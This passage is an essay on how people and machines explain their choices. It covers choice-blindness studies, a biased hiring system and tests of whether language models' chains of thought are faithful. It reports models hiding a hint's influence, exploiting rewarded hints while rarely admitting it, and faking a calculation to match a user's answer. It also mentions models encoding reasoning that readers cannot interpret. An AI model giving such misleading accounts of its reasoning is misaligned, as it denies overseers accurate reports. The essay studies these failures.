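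A robot that blames a dirty sensor for a collision explains what it did but does not justify it. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) treat a justification as an appeal to a norm that overrides the one the robot broke. They cite other work showing that justifications can reduce blame for a robot and restore some lost trust. They also found that when a robot deceived people by hiding something about itself, participants offered the fewest justifications on the robot's behalf and were the most likely to say that someone else was involved.

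Learning that an agent took a risk for a reason can also restore less trust than learning that it made a mistake. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants went on a mission with a human or robotic partner and encountered a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Hearing about the error restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while hearing about the choice restored only trust in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was human.

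This response seems sensible, because a partner that missed the threat would presumably have avoided it if it could, whereas one that chose the risky route may do so again. Some participants might also have agreed with the choice if they had known how urgent the mission was. The partner gave its reason, but that did not show the reason was a good one.

Other studies suggest that people sometimes respond to the mere fact that a machine explains itself. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (December 2025) found evidence that making a robot's behaviour more explainable increases people's trust in it, both in its performance and morally. Understanding what a robot is doing is a reason to trust its performance more. It is less clearly a reason to trust the robot more morally, since one that had learned a cruel rule could explain it just as well.

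The content of an agent's explanation sometimes makes little difference to how people judge its act. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour as good for themselves, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. These explanations had no significant effect when people watched the robot on video, and only limited effects when it was in the room with them. However, people held the robot less responsible for some behaviours when it called them normal.

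An explanation also has to suit the agent that gives it. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, discusses experiments in which a person or a robot offers people a cookie and two dollars. The generosity makes people suspect a hidden catch. In earlier experiments, the agent explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends, which is believable from a person but not from a robot. The 2026 study supports the view that people are less suspicious when the explanation is plausible. They seem right to be suspicious of a robot that claims to have eaten cookies, since that can't be why it made the offer.

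In *Robots in the moral loop*, a November 2025 field study of military decisions, participants received moral advice from a human or a robot. Both groups felt the same conflict between saving more lives and respecting moral principles, but those advised by the robot often doubted that it understood morality. One wrote, "He only sees the end goal." Even some who agreed with the robot's suggestion did not credit the robot, and followed the suggestion for their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

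If people doubt that a robot understands morality, that would be a good reason not to take its word about what to do. But if the robot points out that one plan would lead to fewer deaths, people can check this and decide for themselves how much it matters. An adviser doesn't need to understand morality for the facts it mentions to be good reasons.

### Being answerable for someone else's reasons

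People increasingly have to judge a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and may then have to answer for the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people often can't judge the recommendation properly unless they know the machine's reasons.

Suppose a company's hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender, and automatically excludes her. Perhaps nobody is to blame. The developers may have been unable to foresee this result, and may even have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues think we should avoid such gaps in responsibility. People who can be blamed for a decision have an incentive to make it carefully, and April ought to have someone she can rightly resent, unlike the victim of a natural disaster.

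Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that a human, such as Herbert, the human resources manager, should often make the final decision, but this is not enough. If Herbert follows the system's recommendation without knowing that it is biased, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. They compare this to a case like Thomson's light switch. Since the system is accredited and Herbert is justified in trusting it, he isn't to blame for his ignorance either. If he could see that the system had relied on April's college, hobbies and zip code, he might realise that the college is historically Black and become suspicious.

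Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which Herbert disagrees with the system. He thinks April is one of the best three candidates because she has good grades, relevant experience and a foreign language, but the system doesn't rank her among them. The system might be biased, or it might have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Baum and colleagues say that because Herbert can't tell which, whatever he decides will be arbitrary and he won't be directly responsible for it. If he and the system agree, the system hasn't helped him. Its recommendation is therefore useful only when it might change his mind, which is when he most needs to know the reasons for it.

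This last step seems too quick. In the case of the three switches, someone who passed over the safe one and tried another at random would surely be responsible for the result. Herbert knows he can't explain the disagreement, so he may similarly be to blame if he could interview April again or ask a colleague to read her application but doesn't. Baum and colleagues allow that a good track record can sometimes settle which side to trust. Their argument works best when Herbert has to decide at once and has nothing else to go on.

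Knowing the system's reasons would help Herbert find out where he and it disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, which he can check, or they may agree about the facts but disagree about what those facts favour. Suppose both know that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree and as a reason against hiring her. Herbert agrees that it cancels the value of the degree, but he is unscrupulous and thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be useful to the company. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell whether the bribe had cancelled the value of her degree, counted against hiring her, or both. Baum and colleagues conclude that the system should tell him which facts it treated as reasons, how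 strong they were, and which facts strengthened, weakened or cancelled others.

They use "motivating reasons" to mean the information that played a certain role in producing the system's recommendation. They don't claim that the system is aware of its reasons, as Raz would require. This definition seems enough for Herbert, who needs to know whether April's race affected her ranking, even if the system doesn't understand what race is.

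This argument concerns what Herbert ought to have and leaves open what he would do with it. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, published in October 2026, suggests one danger, which is that he might trust the system more for giving reasons, even bad ones. In four experiments, people involved in physical education imagined receiving advice from an AI system that agreed or conflicted with their own judgement. They trusted the system less when it disagreed with them, but in the fourth experiment this effect was smaller if the system gave its rationale. Since the experiments didn't objectively measure the advice's accuracy, they can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. To find out, experimenters would have to give some people good rationales and others bad ones. If Herbert became equally trusting after reading either kind, the system's reasons would have changed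 his mind without helping him to judge April's application.

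## Can an agent's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

Herbert, who must decide whether to follow a hiring system's recommendation, needs to know the reasons that led to it. A *faithful account* of someone's reasoning reports the considerations that produced the action. People can give an unfaithful account without lying, as Huck does if Arpaly is right that he misunderstands why he didn't turn Jim in. An unfaithful account can also contain good reasons. The system that ranked April last because of her race might produce the true statement that the other candidates have more experience, even though their experience didn't determine her ranking.

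### What people know about their own reasons

People can usually say why they like someone or why they took a job. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that we infer these answers from what would plausibly make a person respond as we did, because we have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements and choices. On this view, we tend to be right when the real influence was noticeable and seems a likely cause, and wrong when it was hard to notice or seems an unlikely one.

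In a well-known experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study in which people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not when the slides showed snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't heartbeats. But when asked how frightened of snakes they were, they didn't report any less fear.

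The shoppers did not know why they preferred the pair on the right, but it doesn't follow that they were wrong about their motivating reasons. The position of the stockings was an explanatory reason, and hardly anyone thinks that being on the right counts in favour of a stocking. If a shopper chose that pair because the knit seemed finer, then she had the finer knit in mind, even though she only imagined the difference. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Still, the shopper might have picked a pair with nothing in mind and thought of the knit only when someone asked her, and her answer would have sounded the same.

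### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not have been theirs. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including the swaps people said afterwards they had noticed raised the total to no more than 26 per cent.

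Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that he liked her dark hair. Others revealed their original reason by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other. Raters found that the explanations people gave after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as those given when there was no swap.

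In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire. This reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from large-scale email monitoring now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

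People corrected just under half of the reversals, often assuming that they had misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice, but nearly a third of the reversals went undetected even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

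### What choice blindness leaves open

Hall and Johansson's group call this effect *choice blindness*, but people may notice more swaps than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 people, using colour photographs for some and faces for the others. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and asked afterwards which pictures had been the wrong ones. Pupils widened after swaps even when people didn't mention them. Judging by what participants could identify later, they had noticed an estimated 65.5 per cent of the swaps they didn't report. Many thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

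Most of the evidence for that estimate comes from the colour photographs, where people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. With faces, they identified only 20 of 68. Participants also had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. So there may be real choice blindness about faces, though less than the 2005 figures suggest. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's political answers in Argentina and found an intermediate result. People were less confident about the altered answers even if they hadn't detected the change.

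This gives a judge only limited reassurance. Ten people in the experiment with colour photographs never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew which picture they had chosen, but they still made up an explanation for choosing a different one.

None of these experiments involved much deliberation. Participants compared two pictures or ticked a box, and the experimenters then misled them about what they had done. Before Bridges decided to bake a cake for his neighbour, he considered whether it would interfere with anything else he cared about, and he could remember doing so. The Chancellor might have spent months discussing her tax. The experiments do not show that people are usually wrong about decisions like these, or even that the participants had no reasons for their original choices. But they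 do show that people can make up confident, detailed explanations, so an explanation with these qualities may still be unfaithful. What someone said before acting and how they behave when circumstances change are better evidence.

### Testing a chain of thought

A language model's *chain of thought* is text that it produces on the way to an answer, such as the steps of a calculation. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Reading one seems more promising than asking people to explain themselves afterwards, because the model produces its answer partly from that text. But other things can influence the answer without appearing in the text, and the text itself may have little influence. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answers varied from task to task.

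The usual test of faithfulness has three steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the chain of thought gives only scientific reasons for C, it has probably left out what caused the switch.

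*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that earlier models could fail this kind of test. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had A as its answer. This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations didn't mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but acknowledged it less than 2 per cent of the time.

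Those two models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. The way a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 79.4 per cent for hints based on improperly obtained information.

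In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. The difference may instead arise because a final answer usually explains why the answer is correct, not how the model reached it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

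### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model begins its chain of thought with "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out" and then gives a scientific argument for C. It mentions the professor but presents the argument as the reason for its answer.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first and simplest searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second sent the cases without such a phrase to three AI judges, who decided by majority vote. The third asked a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases each method counted as faithful, for four of the models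 and for all 12 together.

| Model | Phrases only | Phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the 12 models by the second method but only seventh by the third. The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the chain was faithful by the second method but not according to Claude Sonnet 4, while the reverse happened only twice. DeepSeek-R1's scores here are far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported, though they used different prompts and another version of the model.

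A judge who wants to know why the model answered C should prefer the stricter standard, because a chain of thought that mentions a hint and then attributes the answer to something else is misleading. But applying the stricter standard requires interpreting the chain, and Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct.

All three methods also test only for influences that the experimenters introduced. A model that acknowledges the professor's opinion might leave out something else that mattered just as much. Still, Baker and colleagues argue that even unfaithful chains of thought may remain useful for monitoring models. If a model's chain of thought contains a plan to break into a server, we have a good reason to stop the model, even if the chain leaves out some of what led to the plan.

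It is also unclear whether an omitted hint was a reason that the model concealed. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model could treat it as a reason for choosing C. But the hint might instead make arguments for C seem stronger, as the position of the stockings did for the stockings people chose. The chain of thought would then leave out part of the explanation, without necessarily misreporting what the model treated as a reason. The hint test can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

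### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the computation between the question and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features contributed to the outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to add 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when they asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

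The researchers also gave the model a problem that it couldn't work out, involving the cosine of a large number, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation confirming that answer. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine value that would produce it. We could suspect this from the chain of thought alone, but not establish it.

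Internal evidence is especially useful when we can't take the text at face value. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning steps in text in ways human readers can't interpret. However, Lindsey and colleagues had to trace a simplified substitute for the model, which may work differently from the original. They said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

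Finding a representation inside a model also does not show that it affected the model's output. A hiring system might represent April's race without using it to rank her. Researchers can test this by suppressing the representation and seeing whether her ranking changes. This is like the earlier test of changing one fact about a nut allergy, except that the change is inside the system.

Even a complete causal explanation of a model's behaviour might not show that the model acts for reasons in Raz's sense, because it might not establish whether the model recognised anything as a reason. Evidence from inside the model can more easily show that the model's account of its own reasoning is unfaithful.

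### What an evaluator should score

The easiest way to test how well a model makes moral decisions is to give it multiple-choice questions and count the answers that people agree with. But a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, as Kant's shopkeeper gives the right change only because it is good for business, and many moral questions have more than one reasonable answer.

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, scores the reasoning instead. For its 1,000 moral scenarios, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, such as identifying a relevant consideration or weighing a trade-off. Models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and science did not predict their MoReBench scores.

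*NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores actions and reasons together. A model is given about five seconds of video from someone's point of view and must propose what that person could reasonably do next, then link each action to reasons and each reason to facts visible in the scene. The main test uses 190 clips that people annotated in the same way. For each clip, the model gets scores between 0 and 1 for its actions (A), the facts it identifies (F), and how well it connects the right facts and reasons to each action (S). The overall score is the geometric mean, (A × F × S)^(1/3).

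The geometric mean makes it harder to compensate for bad reasons with good actions. If a model scores 0.9 for both actions and facts but only 0.3 for support, its ordinary average is 0.7, while its geometric mean is about 0.62. But human annotations still scored 0.83 overall when the researchers replaced only the reasons with wrong ones. Someone who cares mainly about reasons should therefore look at the support score separately.

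The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385. The models were usually better at identifying facts than at listing the reasonable actions. Sometimes a model suggested roughly the right action for the wrong reason. In one clip of a badminton game, the camera wearer has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. A model suggested serving it over the net, which the test counted as quite similar to the right action, but its reasons were about keeping the rally going and left out the other player.

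These low scores do not show that the models would usually behave badly, because many actions can be reasonable without being on the list. When three people each suggested one action for 30 of the clips, their suggestions matched the annotations with an average score of 0.257, while the models' suggestions scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set. The researchers say that this isn't a controlled comparison. When two people annotated the same clip, they agreed more about the reasons (0.91) than about which action to choose (0.61). This is some support for scoring reasons, since people who would act differently can still recognise the same considerations.

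But a model could do well on either test without giving a faithful account. Both tests measure whether the reasons a model gives are good, and it could give good reasons that had nothing to do with its choice. Haas and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry they call the facsimile problem. A model may give an appropriate moral response because it resembles responses in its training data, without recognising what matters morally in the case. Its answer alone might not reveal that it had imitated moral competence.

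One way to detect imitation is to test a model on unfamiliar cases where the obvious clue suggests the wrong answer. For example, a model trained on many statements that lying is wrong might condemn an actor for saying false things on stage. We can also test a stated reason by changing only the fact it cites. Suppose a model is shown a video and recommends handing the shuttlecock to the other player because she is waiting for it, but still recommends this after we edit the video so that she has walked away. Then either her waiting was not its reason, or it had other reasons that it did not mention.

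How much this matters depends on what we use the model for. When a model gives advice, we can often check the facts it mentions, whatever led it to mention them. But to find out whether a hiring system discriminates, we need to know what led to its recommendations, however good its stated reasons are.

### A double standard?

We accept explanations from people every day, even though some of them are as unfaithful as a language model's. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that we should therefore not hold machines to a higher standard. They worry that regulators overestimate how transparent people are, and so demand more of algorithms than is necessary or helpful. When a judge refuses bail, we ask what considerations led her to do so, such as the risk that the defendant will run away, not what her neurons were doing. Zerilli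 and colleagues think we should want the same sort of explanation from an algorithm, rather than a description of its inner workings.

This seems right about the form an explanation should take. A list of a hiring system's millions of parameters would be useless to Herbert, even though it would leave nothing out. But we also need to know whether the simpler explanation is true, and to find out we may have to look at the system's inner workings, as the researchers did with the cosine problem. Herbert doesn't need to do this himself, as long as someone has.

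In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that in two kinds of situation we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they apply this double standard to automated transport. If a human driver goes through a stop sign, we can guess that she was distracted or in a hurry, and we know roughly what to do about either. But if a self-driving car does so because a few stickers on the sign changed how its software classified the image, an explanation in terms of what it believed and wanted, such as "it thought the sign was something else", would not tell us when this might happen again. For that, we would need to know how the software processes images.

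A company might also use the same system to make thousands of decisions, so an undetected bias could do much more harm than one prejudiced manager. A machine is also much easier to test than a person. We can give a hiring system April's application a hundred times and change only her race, whereas Herbert would remember it after the first time. It seems fair to ask for evidence that is easy to get and might reveal a serious wrong.

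Zerilli and colleagues could reply that these considerations do not depend on whether a machine makes the decision. A person who makes thousands of important decisions should also expect more scrutiny, and some machines do nothing important. It seems we could also accept their comparison and conclude that we should ask more of people. If interviewers can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions, an employer could ask them to write down their criteria before they meet the candidates. They might still not follow those criteria, but they would find it harder to invent new ones for rejecting April.
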